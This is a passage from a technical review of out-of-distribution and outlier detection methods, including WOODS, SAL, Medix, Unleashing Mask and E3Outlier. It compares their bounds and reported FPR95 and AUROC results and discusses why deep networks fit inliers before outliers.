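An unfamiliar input can even have more of the features that raise confidence than an inlier does. In *Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection*, Park, Hong and colleagues (2021) changed one attribute of the data at a time and kept the classes the same. This is covariate shift, so a low detection rate isn't always a fault, but the experiments show which way confidence moves as inputs become less like the training data.

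The first classifier predicted gender from the faces of 26-year-olds, and the team then gave it faces of younger people, down to age 1. The second judged whether book reviews from 2005 were positive or negative, and the team then gave it later reviews, up to 2014. The third predicted sex from X-rays of children's hands, and the team varied the X-rays' brightness. For each classifier, the team compared MSP with ODIN, another confidence score, and with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features lie from the clusters of the known classes.

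| Shift | MSP and ODIN | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Younger faces | Detected it | Failed |
| Later reviews | AUROC below 0.5 | Detected it |
| Brightness of X-rays | Detected it | Detected it |

Plots of the features explain the pattern. As the faces got younger, they moved into the space between the two class clusters, where the classifier was unsure, but they stayed close to the inliers. Later reviews moved away from both the inliers and the boundary between positive and negative, so confidence rose.

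The later reviews were shorter and used more adjectives, which may be why confidence rose. Adjectives such as "wonderful" could give a sentiment classifier more of the evidence it learned to use, but the experiment did not isolate this cause.

If confidence moves in the wrong direction, changing the threshold cannot correct it. Park and colleagues instead change the training loss so that the Mahalanobis distance works on all three shifts. They suspect that ordinary cross-entropy leaves the classes too close together, so an input between two clusters is never far from both. Their method requires retraining, and it improves the distance score, so a developer who adopts it uses distance instead of confidence for detection.

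### Memorised atypical examples

How long a classifier trains also affects how well its scores detect out-of-distribution data. In *Unleashing Mask*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2023) measured detection throughout the training of CIFAR-10 classifiers, mostly with the energy score. FPR95 improved until about epoch 60 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), then worsened until training ended at epoch 100. They also found that detection was better partway through training than at the end with other network designs, training schedules and datasets.

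After epoch 60, the classifier was becoming worse at recognising outliers even though its loss on held-out inliers was still falling, so ordinary overfitting is unlikely to explain the decline.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the decline to fitting atypical training examples. Networks tend to learn typical examples first. The examples the classifier still got wrong at epoch 60 lay near the boundaries between classes and often looked unusual for their class. To fit them, the network has to treat a wider variety of features as evidence for each class, and some outliers have those features too. Between epochs 60 and 100, the classifier became more confident on both inliers and outliers, and the energy scores of the two groups overlapped more.

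The timing and appearance of these examples support this explanation, but other things also change late in training. The team therefore continued training on the typical and atypical examples separately, and concluded that the atypical ones may impair detection.

Simply stopping at the best epoch would require outliers to identify it, and developers often start from a classifier that has already finished training. Unleashing Mask (UM) tries to return such a classifier to the earlier stage using only inliers. It first disables some of the network's weights at random and measures the average training loss of the damaged network. Atypical examples are more sensitive to this damage, so the measured loss approximates the loss of a network that has not memorised them. UM then trains the original network towards that value:

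UM loss = |current loss − target loss| + target loss

The last term is constant, so it doesn't affect training. If the current loss is 0.001 and the target is 0.1, training raises the loss until it reaches 0.1. If the loss overshoots, training lowers it again. The network should forget the atypical examples first, so nobody has to identify them individually.

Forgetting them can lower classification accuracy. On CIFAR-10, UM reduced the average FPR95 of the energy score from 43% to 33%, but accuracy fell from 94.0% to 92.8%. On CIFAR-100, FPR95 fell only from 78% to 74%, AUROC did not improve, and accuracy dropped from 74.9% to 64.6%. A variant called UMAP avoids the loss of accuracy by learning which weights to switch off for detection, while the full network continues to classify. It reached an FPR95 of 31% on CIFAR-10 and 72% on CIFAR-100, although its AUROC on CIFAR-100 was slightly lower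 than that of the unmodified network. UMAP requires running two versions of the network on each input.

UM did not help with near outliers. With CIFAR-100 images as outliers for the CIFAR-10 classifier, FPR95 stayed at 55% and AUROC fell from 0.890 to 0.883. But with texture images as outliers, FPR95 fell from 57% to 42%. Memorisation therefore seems to matter more for outliers that look quite different from the inliers.

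UM may also conflict with the correction for class frequency. ImOOD pushes the detector to accept rare inliers, while UM makes the network forget unusual examples, which might include many from rare classes. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have the same number of examples in every class, so we can't tell from the results on them how large this conflict would be.

### Inherited biases and model bias

All of these biases can appear in a classifier trained only on labelled inliers. Model bias is the narrower tendency to score outliers as inliers because labelled inliers shaped what the model learned. It becomes a separate question when a system also learns from an unlabelled mixture, because the labelled examples might dominate training so strongly that the outliers in the mixture have little influence on the model.

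Evidence that a confidence score inherits bias doesn't establish that labelled data dominates a mixture. Labelled data might dominate even with balanced classes and varied backgrounds, and a classifier with badly imbalanced classes might still learn a lot from the mixture. The errors also differ, since class imbalance makes a detector reject rare inliers as well as accept outliers. Testing for domination would require varying the influence of the labelled data during training while keeping the classes, backgrounds and network the same.

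## Can a classifier of known classes sort an unlabelled mixture?

Training a classifier on outliers is a direct way to correct its biases about them. Developers can collect outliers in advance, as the correction for class frequency required, but the collection may not resemble the outliers the classifier later receives, and someone has to check it for stray inliers. An unlabelled mixture gathered while the system is in use takes almost no effort to collect and contains the outliers the system actually receives, but nobody knows which examples are outliers.

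A crude solution is to treat the whole mixture as outliers. Outlier Exposure trains a classifier to spread its probability evenly over the known classes for every example in an outlier collection. Katz-Samuels and colleagues applied it to mixtures that were 90% inliers, with CIFAR-100 as the known data, and tested it on further outliers from the same source. Averaged over five sources, FPR95 was 19%, against 80% for the MSP of an ordinary classifier. The inliers in the mixture did less harm than one might expect, presumably because the labelled inliers counteract their effect but not that of the outliers. But accuracy on the known classes was 71.7%, about three points lower than with the team's own method on the same data.

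A developer could first run the classifier on the mixture and keep only the low-confidence inputs as candidate outliers. On CIFAR-100, with photographs of textures as outliers, an MSP threshold that accepts 95% of inliers also accepts 83% of the textures (an FPR95 of 83%). In a mixture of 900 inliers and 100 textures, that threshold would flag 45 inliers and only 17 textures, so nearly three-quarters of the candidates would be inliers. Because the candidates include only low-confidence inputs, a second detector trained on them would have no examples of the outliers that the classifier confidently mistakes for known objects.

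In *Medix*, Abbas, Falahati and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on mixtures that were half outliers. They flagged low-confidence examples and trained a second detector to separate them from the labelled inliers. On CIFAR-100, FPR95 fell from 85% to 35% for house numbers and from 83% to 56% for textures. When they used a different filter to pick the second detector's training outliers, FPR95 was 0.2% and 8%, so poor sorting caused most of the remaining error.

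### Two complaints about labelled data

Geng and colleagues, whose LoD method labels the whole mixture as an extra class, argue that in earlier methods of using a mixture, labelled inliers dominate training and bias the model, especially when the method filters the mixture first and then trains a second detector. They also argue that filtering needs a threshold, which a developer can't choose well without a set of pure outliers.

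If the filter relies on a classifier trained only on labelled inliers, the unlabelled mixture doesn't affect that classifier's weights. If a model trains on both at once, whether the labelled data dominates depends on how strongly each affects the weights.

Geng and colleagues don't measure this influence in the earlier methods. Their formal argument is about LoD itself and compares how many labelled and unlabelled inliers each training batch contains. But LoD's loss averages over the labelled examples and the mixture separately, so these counts alone don't determine which group has more influence.

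### Training on the mixture under constraints

WOODS, the method of Katz-Samuels and colleagues, trains on labelled inliers and the mixture together. It starts from a trained classifier and adjusts the weights to solve a constrained optimisation problem:

minimise the share of the mixture that the detector accepts,
subject to: share of labelled inliers rejected ≤ α, and classification loss on labelled inliers ≤ τ

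The team set α to 5% and τ to twice the loss of the starting classifier. As the contamination formula implies, this objective pushes the detector to reject outliers.

The detector computes an energy score for each input and accepts the input if its energy is negative. Gradient descent can't directly minimise the number of accepted inputs, because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves that number unchanged. WOODS therefore replaces each yes-or-no decision with a sigmoid, a curve that falls smoothly from 1 to 0 as energy rises. With a slope of 1, inputs with energies of −4, 0 and 4 count as 0.98, 0.50 and 0.02 of an acceptance.

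To enforce the constraints, WOODS uses the augmented Lagrangian method, which adds a penalty to the loss for each of them. If u is the amount by which a quantity exceeds its limit, the penalty is

λu + (β/2)u², as long as λ + βu ≥ 0

Suppose the detector rejects 8% of labelled inliers, so u is 0.03. With λ = 1 and β = 10, the penalty is 0.0345. After each epoch, WOODS raises λ if the detector still exceeds the limit, and it multiplies β by 1.1 or 1.5 if the excess is larger than a set tolerance. The penalty for a given excess therefore keeps growing while the violation persists. When the quantity is far enough below its limit that λ + βu is negative, the penalty is constant and has no effect on the weights.

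This design limits how far labelled data can dominate. When the detector satisfies both constraints by a margin, only the mixture affects the weights. The limits were somewhat loose in practice because the team allowed a tolerance of 0.05 on the inlier constraint, as large as α itself.

Katz-Samuels and colleagues also prove that, with two known classes, the detector's error on outliers exceeds the best achievable error by at most a term that shrinks with more data and grows in proportion to 1/π. This bound is useful only if the model cannot fit random labels, but deep networks can. The team argues that several features of the training, such as a low learning rate and the need to keep classifying well, restrain the network, but does not prove this.

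With CIFAR-100 as inliers and 10% outliers in the mixture, WOODS had an average FPR95 of 11.5% and an accuracy of 74.8%. A variant that replaces the energy score with a small extra network had an average FPR95 of 7.8%, the figure later papers quote for WOODS. The variant's FPR95 ranged from about 0.1% on house numbers to 30% on photographs of places. The team used some known outliers for validation, so these results did not come from unlabelled mixtures alone.

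### Filtering by gradients

SAL, short for Separate And Learn, is the method of Du and colleagues. It sorts the mixture before training on it:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled inliers.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for each labelled inlier, and average these to get a reference gradient.
3. For each example in the mixture, compute the gradient with the classifier's predicted label as the target, and subtract the reference gradient.
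4. Find the direction v in which these differences are largest overall. It is the top singular vector of the matrix that contains them.
5. Project each difference onto v and square the result to get the example's score.
6. Set a threshold that, for instance, 95% of labelled inliers fall below, and take the mixture examples above it as candidate outliers.
7. Train a second detector to separate the labelled inliers from the candidates, while the network continues to learn the known classes.

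Suppose a network has only two weights, and the differences for four examples are (0.2, 0.1), (−0.1, 0.2), (3, 4) and (0.4, −0.3). The top singular vector v is (0.6, 0.8), which is the direction of the third example. The scores are 0.04, 0.01, 25 and 0. If the first two examples are inliers and the others are outliers, a threshold of 0.1 catches the outlier with the large gradient but misses the other, whose gradient is at right angles to v.

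The gradients also depend on the classifier's confidence. In the network's last layer, the gradient for each class is the feature vector z times a factor. The factor is p − 1 for the predicted class and p for every other class, where p is the class's probability. For the photograph with probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, the factors are −0.064, 0.047 and 0.017. For an input with an MSP of 0.997, the largest factor is about 0.003 in size. SAL takes its gradients from the penultimate layer, where the same factors scale them. An outlier that the classifier confidently assigns to a known class therefore tends to have a very small gradient, like an inlier that the classifier has learned well, so the classifier's bias can enter the filter.

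The predicted labels are still useful. When Du and colleagues replaced them with random ones, average FPR95 on CIFAR-100 rose from 1.9% to 57.4%. A random label is usually wrong for an inlier, so the inlier gets a large gradient and looks like an outlier.

The way SAL turns gradients into a score also matters. GradNorm, an earlier score, compares the softmax output with an even split over the classes and measures the length of the resulting gradient, without projecting it onto a direction that the outliers in the mixture share. Using GradNorm as the filter, with the same kind of second detector, raised average FPR95 from 1.88% to 23.84%. Nearly all of the increase came from images of places, where FPR95 rose from 4% to 62%, and textures, where it rose from 6% to 50%. GradNorm also uses a different target from SAL's score, so the comparison doesn't show how much the projection alone contributes.

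### SAL's error bounds and measured errors

Du and colleagues prove bounds on both of SAL's filtering errors. Each bound holds with high probability if there is enough data and the mixture's gradients differ enough from those of the labelled inliers.

SAL mislabels some inliers as outliers. The main term in the bound on their share is proportional to the lowest loss the classifier could achieve on inliers, and the rest of the bound shrinks as labelled and unlabelled data grow. When inliers are easy to classify, few of them should therefore end up in the candidate set.

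The bound on the share of outliers misclassified as inliers depends mainly on how much the two sets of gradients differ. If they differ enough, the main term is zero and only the terms that account for limited data remain. Another bound limits how far the second detector's error can exceed the best achievable error, based on the filtering errors and the amount of data.

The team checked the condition on the gradients with textures as outliers. In a mixture that was half outliers, the difference was 2.49, well above the 0.71 or so that the condition requires if the lowest achievable loss is close to zero. SAL still misfiled 20% of the outliers. This is consistent with the theorem, because its terms for limited data grow with the number of parameters, and the network has far more parameters than there were labelled images (25,000). The theory identifies conditions that make filtering easier,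 but it doesn't predict how accurate the filter will be on a real network.

The measured errors at an outlier share of 10%, again with textures as outliers, were:

| Labelled inliers | Inliers misfiled | Outliers misfiled | FPR95 after the second detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.8% | 17% | 0.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3.7% | 30% | 5.7% |

Du and colleagues attribute the higher errors on CIFAR-100 to the harder classification task, since predicted labels are wrong more often with 100 classes. At the CIFAR-100 rates, a mixture of 900 inliers and 100 textures would produce a candidate set of about 33 inliers and 70 textures, so almost a third of the examples used as outliers to train the second detector would be inliers.

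The second detector still missed only 5.7% of new textures, probably because the textures that SAL caught resembled the ones it missed and the labelled inliers counteracted the misfiled inliers. Scoring new images with the filter alone gave an average FPR95 of 33.6% on CIFAR-100 and 16.9% on CIFAR-10. Adding the second detector reduced these averages to 1.9% and 0.7%. Most of SAL's final accuracy therefore depends on training with real outliers, though they are imperfectly sorted.

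### Filtering by medians

Medix, which Abbas and colleagues published in October 2025, keeps SAL's predicted labels and second detector but replaces the projection with a median. For each weight it considers, Medix takes the median gradient across the mixture. It then measures the distance between the vector of these medians and the average gradient of the labelled inliers. In a preliminary experiment, this distance grew steadily as the team added pictures of house numbers to 10,000 CIFAR-10 images.

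Medix reverses that process. It calculates how much removing each example from the mixture would shrink the distance, then removes the k examples with the largest effect. It repeats this until another removal would hardly change the distance. The removed examples become the candidate outliers.

A median is less sensitive to extreme values than a mean. If five examples have gradients of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 100 for one weight, the mean is 21.2 and the median is 2. Removing either the 3 or the 100 lowers the median to 1.5. Medix therefore responds to which side of the median an example is on, but not how far away it is. An example stands out if it is on the wrong side for many weights.

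The guarantees apply to an idealised filter that is given the number of inliers in the mixture and finds the best subset of that size. The real algorithm has neither the number nor the best subset, and it removes between 4,000 and 20,000 examples at a time. Even for the ideal filter, the bounds are weak. The bound on misfiled inliers includes the term π/(1 − π), which reaches 100% at π = 0.5, the share in the main experiments. This bound also gives little information about medians, because it follows from the size of the subset alone. The same limit applies to a random subset with as many examples as there are inliers, since each outlier in it takes the place of one inlier.

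The bound on misfiled outliers includes the term (1 − π)/(2π), which exceeds 100% when π is below one-third. The bounds for inliers and outliers can both be informative only when π is between one-third and one-half. At π = 0.4, this term alone is 75%, and the corresponding term in the inlier bound is 67%.

The experimental results are much better than the bounds suggest. The table gives FPR95 averaged over the same five outlier sources.

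| Method | Outlier share | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | No mixture | 50.0% | 79.9% |
| WOODS | 10% | 3.8% | 7.8% |
| SAL | 10% | 0.7% | 1.9% |
| WOODS | 50% | 3.4% | 6.7% |
| Medix | 50% | 0.8% | 5.4% |
| SAL | 50% | Not reported | 1.4% |

Abbas and colleagues leave SAL out of their comparisons. The SAL figure for CIFAR-100 at an outlier share of 50% comes from Geng and colleagues and is well below Medix's. Much of the difference comes from photographs of places, where FPR95 was 16% for Medix and 1.3% for SAL.

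Medix's advantage over WOODS also varies. With a larger network on CIFAR-100, FPR95 on places was 4% for Medix and 48% for WOODS. With ImageNet as inliers and textures as outliers, WOODS was slightly better, with 5.4% against Medix's 7.5%. Medix's filter is slow, taking 75 to 91 minutes to sort about 15,000 images on a high-end GPU.

### How far the complaints hold

SAL can set its threshold from labelled inliers alone, so the complaint about thresholds is only partly right. The developer then knows roughly how many inliers the filter will mistake for outliers, but not how many outliers it will miss. Other settings are harder to choose without known outliers. Katz-Samuels and colleagues used some known outliers for validation, and Abbas and colleagues chose k and the stopping rule to maximise detection performance, which would normally require known outliers too.

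The complaint about labelled data applies to the filters in SAL and Medix because neither filter's classifier trains on the mixture. The mixture determines SAL's direction v and Medix's medians, but both depend on features that the classifier learned from inliers. SAL misfiled 17% and 30% of textures, which is the kind of error that Geng and colleagues describe. But the final FPR95 of 0.9% and 5.7% shows that a biased filter doesn't necessarily lead to a biased detector. The filter only has to find enough outliers that resemble the ones it misses.

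SAL's error rate is much higher on near outliers. Its FPR95 was 24.5% with CIFAR-10 as inliers and CIFAR-100 as outliers, and 29.7% with half of the CIFAR-100 classes as inliers and the other half as outliers. WOODS did worse in both tests, at 38.9% and 41.3%. Since WOODS trains on the mixture from the start, this is evidence against the claim that labelled data causes the most trouble in methods that filter first.

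The best support for the complaint comes from Geng and colleagues' tests, which used six CIFAR-10 classes as inliers and the other four as outliers. SAL's FPR95 stayed at about 13% whether outliers made up 10% or 90% of the mixture, while Outlier Exposure's improved from 31% to 6%. The additional outliers evidently contained useful information that SAL didn't exploit. Using a classifier that never trains on the mixture would explain this, because the filter would keep missing the same kinds of outlier however many there were. But the methods also differ in their losses and in how they train on the outliers, so the comparison doesn't establish that labelled data is the cause.

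## Why are inliers learned before outliers?

Unlike the filters in SAL and Medix, a detector that trains on the mixture itself and compares the losses as they fall needs no labels. Suppose an autoencoder trains on 950 photographs of skin and 50 unrelated pictures, with no labels to tell them apart. For part of the training, the unrelated pictures usually have a higher loss. This is called inlier priority, and it has two standard explanations, one based on the number of inliers and the other on the direction of their gradients.

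### Weight in the average loss

Training reduces the average loss over all examples. *Unleashing the Potential of Unsupervised Deep Outlier Detection through Automated Training Stopping* (2023) splits this average into the mean losses of the two groups, weighted by their shares:

L = (1 − π) L_in + π L_out

If outliers make up 5% of the data (π = 0.05), lowering the mean inlier loss by 0.1 reduces the total loss by 0.095, while lowering the mean outlier loss by 0.1 reduces it by only 0.005.

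This argument is incomplete, because an inlier counts no more in the loss than an outlier does. If 950 inliers had nothing in common, fitting one wouldn't help fit the others, and an inlier would have no advantage over an outlier. Being in the majority helps inliers only if the same change to the model's weights lowers the loss on many of them at once.

### Gradients that agree

Gradient descent moves the weights against the mean gradient of all the examples, here written ḡ, and not against the gradient g_i of any one of them. In *Effective End-to-end Unsupervised Outlier Detection via Inlier Priority of Discriminative Network*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2019) measure how much of this shared update benefits example i. They project the mean gradient onto the direction of the example's own gradient:

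d_i = (ḡ · g_i) / ‖g_i‖

For a small learning rate η, the example's loss falls by about η‖g_i‖d_i. A larger gradient therefore makes the loss fall more, but only if it points in roughly the same direction as the mean gradient.

Suppose a network has two weights and trains on four inliers and two outliers. The mean of the six gradients below is (0.8, 0.1), and the last column assumes a learning rate of 0.1.

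| Example | Gradient | Length | d_i | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of the inliers | (1, 0.2) | 1.02 | 0.80 | 0.082 |
| The other two inliers | (1, −0.2) | 1.02 | 0.76 | 0.078 |
| First outlier | (0, 2) | 2.00 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| Second outlier | (0.8, −1.4) | 1.61 | 0.31 | 0.050 |

The outliers have longer gradients than the inliers, but these largely cancel when added. Their lengths total 3.6, while their vector sum, (0.8, 0.6), has length 1. The inlier gradients barely cancel. In this step, the mean inlier loss falls by 0.080 and the mean outlier loss by 0.035, so the loss gap widens.

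The inliers' advantage is temporary, because their gradients shrink once the network fits them well. If the inlier gradients shrink to a tenth of their length and the outlier gradients stay the same, the next step lowers the mean inlier loss by 0.002 and the mean outlier loss by 0.011, so the gap between the two losses starts to close. A reviewer of the paper predicted this in comments published by NeurIPS (2019), and added that a large enough network would go on to fit the outliers too.

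*GradStop* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) measured the gradients of inliers and outliers in an autoencoder, using a botany dataset called cover in which 0.96% of the examples are outliers. Early in training, the summed gradient of the inliers was much longer than that of the outliers, but the average outlier had a longer gradient than the average inlier throughout.

They also prove a condition under which the loss gap must grow in a given step. Let R be the number of inliers per outlier, r the length of the summed inlier gradient divided by that of the summed outlier gradient, and θ the angle between the two sums. If the loss is smooth and the learning rate is small enough for both groups' losses to fall, the gap grows whenever

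r > R cos θ + √(R² cos² θ + 2R + 1)

With 10% outliers, R is 9, and r has to exceed 4.4 if the two sums are at right angles or 10.8 if they are 60 degrees apart. The threshold is higher at 60 degrees because a step that fits the inliers also partly fits the outliers. The condition is stricter than necessary. In the example with six gradients, the gap still widens even though r is 4, below the threshold of 4.35.

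Inlier priority also depends on the loss. Zhang and colleagues trained an autoencoder and DeepSVDD, which maps all examples into as small a sphere as possible, on the vowels dataset. The autoencoder's AUROC rose throughout training, while DeepSVDD's fell from the start. They argue that shrinking the sphere gives more influence to the points far from its centre, which offsets the inliers' advantage in numbers. Over 47 datasets, fully trained DeepSVDD had an average AUROC of 0.502, no better than guessing, compared with 0.758 for the autoencoder.

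### E3Outlier and self-made labels

Reconstruction isn't ideal for making inlier gradients agree. Two photographs of horses can differ at nearly every pixel, so, as Wang and colleagues argue, an autoencoder has no common target to learn from them. Their method, E3Outlier, gives all the images a shared classification task. It applies 111 operations, built from rotations, flips, shifts and rearranged patches, to each image and trains a network to recognise which operation produced each result. The operation serves as the label, so the images need no manual annotation. To tell that a horse is upside down, the network has to learn something about how horses look, and that should help more with other horses than with aeroplanes.

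On three image datasets, the projection d_i in the network's last layer was about the same for inliers and outliers at first, then became clearly higher for inliers.

Their theoretical argument was weaker. For a small network with random initial weights, they derived that the expected squared length of the summed inlier gradient is about (N_in/N_out)² times that of the summed outlier gradient, where N_in and N_out are the numbers of inliers and outliers. With 10% outliers, the inlier sum would be about nine times as long, but there are also nine times as many inliers, so the average contribution per example is the same in both groups. The NeurIPS (2019) meta-review called the result seemingly obvious and pointed out that it would apply equally to autoencoders. The derivation is consistent with the two groups having similar projections at the start, but it doesn't explain why they diverge.

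To score an image, E3Outlier computes the negative entropy of the predicted probabilities for each of its 111 versions, and averages the results:

S(x) = (1/K) Σ_y Σ_t p_t(x_y) log p_t(x_y)

Here K is 111, x_y is the image after operation y, and p_t is the probability of operation t. Low scores indicate outliers. If there were only three operations, a sharp prediction of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017 would contribute −0.27 to the score, and an even split would contribute −1.10.

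The team also tried two simpler scores. One was the average probability of the correct operation, which is closely related to the loss. The other was the average largest probability, an MSP over operations instead of object classes. The largest probability worked better than the probability of the correct operation, and negative entropy beat both, by up to 2.3 percentage points of AUROC. A likely reason is that some labels are meaningless, since a flipped "8" is still an "8". Although a confidence score slightly outperformed a loss-based one here, the network had trained on the mixture, so inlier priority had affected its confidence as well.

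In each test, one class supplied the inliers, and the outliers were a random sample of the other classes. The table gives AUROC averaged over the inlier classes. The percentages are the proportions of outliers.

| Dataset | Autoencoder loss, 10% | E3Outlier, 0.5% | E3Outlier, 10% | E3Outlier, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.680 | 0.960 | 0.941 | 0.913 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.703 | 0.936 | 0.933 | 0.912 |
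| CIFAR-10 | 0.559 | 0.874 | 0.835 | 0.793 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.512 | 0.910 | 0.860 | 0.810 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.552 | 0.807 | 0.792 | 0.770 |

These were large improvements in 2019, although the meta-reviewer questioned whether the comparison was fair. E3Outlier used a ten-layer residual network, while the autoencoders had a four-layer encoder and decoder. Having 111 times as many images does not by itself explain E3Outlier's advantage, since training the autoencoder on the same transformed images generally made it worse, with an AUROC of 0.555 on MNIST.

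A comparison within the same network gives better evidence that the training task itself separates the groups. The team fed the network's internal features into an isolation forest, a standard detector that looks for points that random splits easily isolate. On CIFAR-10 this gave an AUROC of 0.640, against 0.835 for the network's own outputs. The journal version, *E3Outlier* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2022), used the scores from one network as training weights for a second, so that likely inliers counted for more. Detection improved further, as expected if the inliers' influence on training separates the groups.

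### A theory of the window

The gradient argument describes single steps. In June 2026, Kim and Kim tried to show how long the separation lasts. They assume that the data form clusters and write each example as

x_i = μ + ξ_i + o_i

where μ is the centre of its cluster, ξ_i is ordinary variation and o_i is an extra displacement. The displacement is zero for inliers and nonzero for outliers. The ordinary variation is never longer than ε_c, and outliers make up at most a share ρ of any cluster. If δ is the distance between the two closest centres, an outlier counts as well separated when its displacement is longer than δ + 2ε_c.

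The model is an autoencoder with one hidden layer, F(x) = Aφ(Wx). Gradient descent trains the encoder weights W, while the decoder weights A stay fixed. The other conditions include a small learning rate, a smooth activation function φ, and initial weights from which the network can readily learn to reproduce every cluster centre. By the theorem, there is then a window of training steps, from T₁ to T₂, in which every inlier has a lower loss than every well-separated outlier.

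The proof starts from a simplified case in which each input is replaced by its cluster centre, while the target is still the original example. The network then gives every member of a cluster the same output, and it does best by outputting the average of their targets. If outliers are 5% of a cluster and each lies at most 0.6 from the centre, they can shift this average by no more than 0.03. The network therefore learns to output a point close to the centre, which gives inliers a small error and outliers an error nearly as large as their distance from the centre.

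With the real inputs, the weights follow a slightly different path. The proof bounds the difference, and the bound grows with the number of steps. T₂ is the point after which the bound is too large to guarantee the separation.

However, the full conditions contradict each other for well-separated outliers. The proof uses a single maximum rate at which the output can change as the input moves. To reproduce the two closest centres, which are δ apart, the output has to change by at least m between them, so the maximum rate is at least m/δ. The proof also requires that the largest change this rate allows over an outlier's displacement is less than m/2. The displacement must then be shorter than δ/2, but a well-separated outlier has a displacement longer than δ, so the theorem as stated doesn't establish that the window exists. The mechanism could still be right, and a finer bound might fix the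 proof, but for now the simulations are the better evidence.

The formulas do suggest what should lengthen the window:

- tight clusters that lie far apart
- clusters of similar size
- a small share of outliers
- initial weights that already reproduce the cluster centres fairly well

Greater distance between clusters lengthens the window, but it also means an outlier must be displaced farther to count as well separated.

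### How the window changes in simulations

Kim and Kim generated 2,000 points in a plane, with three clusters whose centres were 16 units apart and outliers at least 10 units from every centre. They trained a small autoencoder for 1,000 epochs and defined the window as the longest unbroken run of epochs with an AUROC of at least 0.9. This test is looser than the theorem's condition because it allows some errors and includes outliers that aren't well separated. They also trained both layers and used Adam, a more elaborate optimiser than plain gradient descent.

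| What changed | Favourable setting | Window | Unfavourable setting | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier share | 3% | 391 epochs | 25% | 94 epochs |
| Spread within clusters | 1.0 | 372 epochs | 4.0 | 193 epochs |
| Largest to smallest cluster | 1:1 | 596 epochs | 27:1 | 462 epochs |
| Initial error on the centres | 0.40 | 472 epochs | 0.60 | 362 epochs |

All four results went in the predicted direction. Changing the outlier share had the largest effect, shortening the window by about three-quarters. It also lowered the best AUROC from 0.968 to 0.929, which the theory doesn't predict.

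The evidence on initial weights is the most limited because it comes from only three random starting points. The best one had the window that opened earliest and closed latest. But the window for the middle one, with an initial error of 0.55, closed at epoch 433, before the window for the worst one closed at epoch 456.

Even a window of several hundred epochs is hard to use without labels, because a developer can't tell from the training loss when it starts or ends. When Zhang and colleagues trained an autoencoder on the shuttle dataset, its AUROC fluctuated and sometimes declined while the loss kept improving. AUROC did not decline when they removed the outliers from the training data. This is why methods such as ODIM score examples with an underfitted model, and why Huang and colleagues look for a stopping point that requires no labels.

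### Pretrained embeddings and averaged weights

Developers usually can't change the outlier share or the sizes of the clusters, but they can choose the data representation and the initial weights. Kim and Kim therefore recommend replacing raw inputs with embeddings, the internal representations of a network already trained on other data, because these may form tighter clusters. They also recommend running a short warm-up, keeping a running average of the weights during it, and starting the main training from that average.

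They tested both on ODIM and on ALTBI, a 2025 method that also relies on inlier priority and leaves out the largest losses during training. The table gives AUROC.

| Data | Method | Raw inputs | Averaged weights | Averaged weights and embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 tabular datasets | ALTBI | 0.764 | 0.770 | 0.775 |
| 47 tabular datasets | ODIM | 0.759 | 0.766 | 0.766 |
| CIFAR-10 | ALTBI | 0.576 | 0.576 | 0.888 |
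| CIFAR-10 | ODIM | 0.578 | 0.579 | 0.876 |
| Fashion-MNIST | ALTBI | 0.901 | 0.902 | 0.920 |
| Fashion-MNIST | ODIM | 0.893 | 0.892 | 0.902 |
| SVHN | ALTBI | 0.592 | 0.592 | 0.581 |
| SVHN | ODIM | 0.577 | 0.576 | 0.579 |

Averaging the weights added less than 0.01 on tabular data and practically nothing on images. The settings may explain why the gains were so small. The warm-up lasts 50 updates, and each update keeps 99.9% of the previous average. If the average starts at the initial weights, as is usual, those weights still make up 95% of it when the warm-up ends, so it can't have captured much of the inliers' structure.

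Embeddings greatly improved the results on CIFAR-10. In raw photographs, differences in background can outweigh differences between objects, and the embeddings suppress much of that background variation. They came from a vision transformer pretrained on a large collection of images. The improvement therefore shows that good features help, but not how much of the gain comes from a longer window.

On SVHN, the embeddings didn't help, and ALTBI did slightly worse with them. Kim and Kim attribute this to the transformer not forming compact clusters for house numbers. On the tabular dataset shuttle, adding embeddings lowered ODIM's AUROC from 0.981 to 0.709 but hardly changed ALTBI's. An embedding is useful only if it groups the task's inliers, which a developer without labels can't check directly.

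### The frequency bias of loss

The gradient argument doesn't depend on which examples are truly inliers. An example's loss falls quickly if many others have similar gradients. In the example with two weights, an inlier with the gradient (0, 2) would have made the same slow progress as the first outlier. If both outliers had had that gradient, they would have reinforced each other. One step would have lowered each outlier's loss by 0.133 but the mean inlier loss by only 0.067, even though there were still twice as many inliers.

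Loss therefore has its own frequency bias. It can be high for rare inliers and low for outliers that resemble one another, so a detector that relies on it can misclassify both. For example, a skin clinic might collect 1,000 photographs, including 10 of a rare condition that the model is meant to handle and 200 of a new rash that it isn't. The rash photographs could easily reach a low loss first.

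Kim and Kim acknowledge that a model may mistake small clusters for outliers. Their simulation with unequal clusters probably understates this problem, because AUROC counts every inlier equally. If a cluster contains 2% of the inliers, a detector could rank them all as more outlying than every outlier and lose only 0.02 of AUROC. The smallest cluster could therefore have been misjudged throughout the 462-epoch window. Small clusters are also more sensitive to contamination, because the theory limits the share of outliers within each cluster, not just overall. Five outliers assigned to a cluster with 20 inliers make up 20% of it, even if they are a tiny fraction of the dataset.

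The E3Outlier tests mostly avoided the opposite problem, outliers that resemble one another, by sampling outliers at random from all the remaining classes. On CIFAR-10, these were nine different kinds of object. AUROC still fell as outliers became more common. Wang and colleagues consider this reasonable because examples become less outlying as their number grows. That explanation is fair when the majority defines the inliers, but less satisfactory when a developer has a fixed list of known classes. For example, a disease that isn't on the list is still unknown even if it appears often.

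On some standard datasets, outliers tend to have lower losses than inliers. In the tests by Kim and Kim, ALTBI with its original inputs had an AUROC of 0.349 on Wilt, a botany dataset with 5% outliers, and 0.385 on vertebral, a biology dataset with 12.5%. A small outlier share therefore doesn't guarantee inlier priority, though the results don't show whether clustering caused the lower outlier losses.

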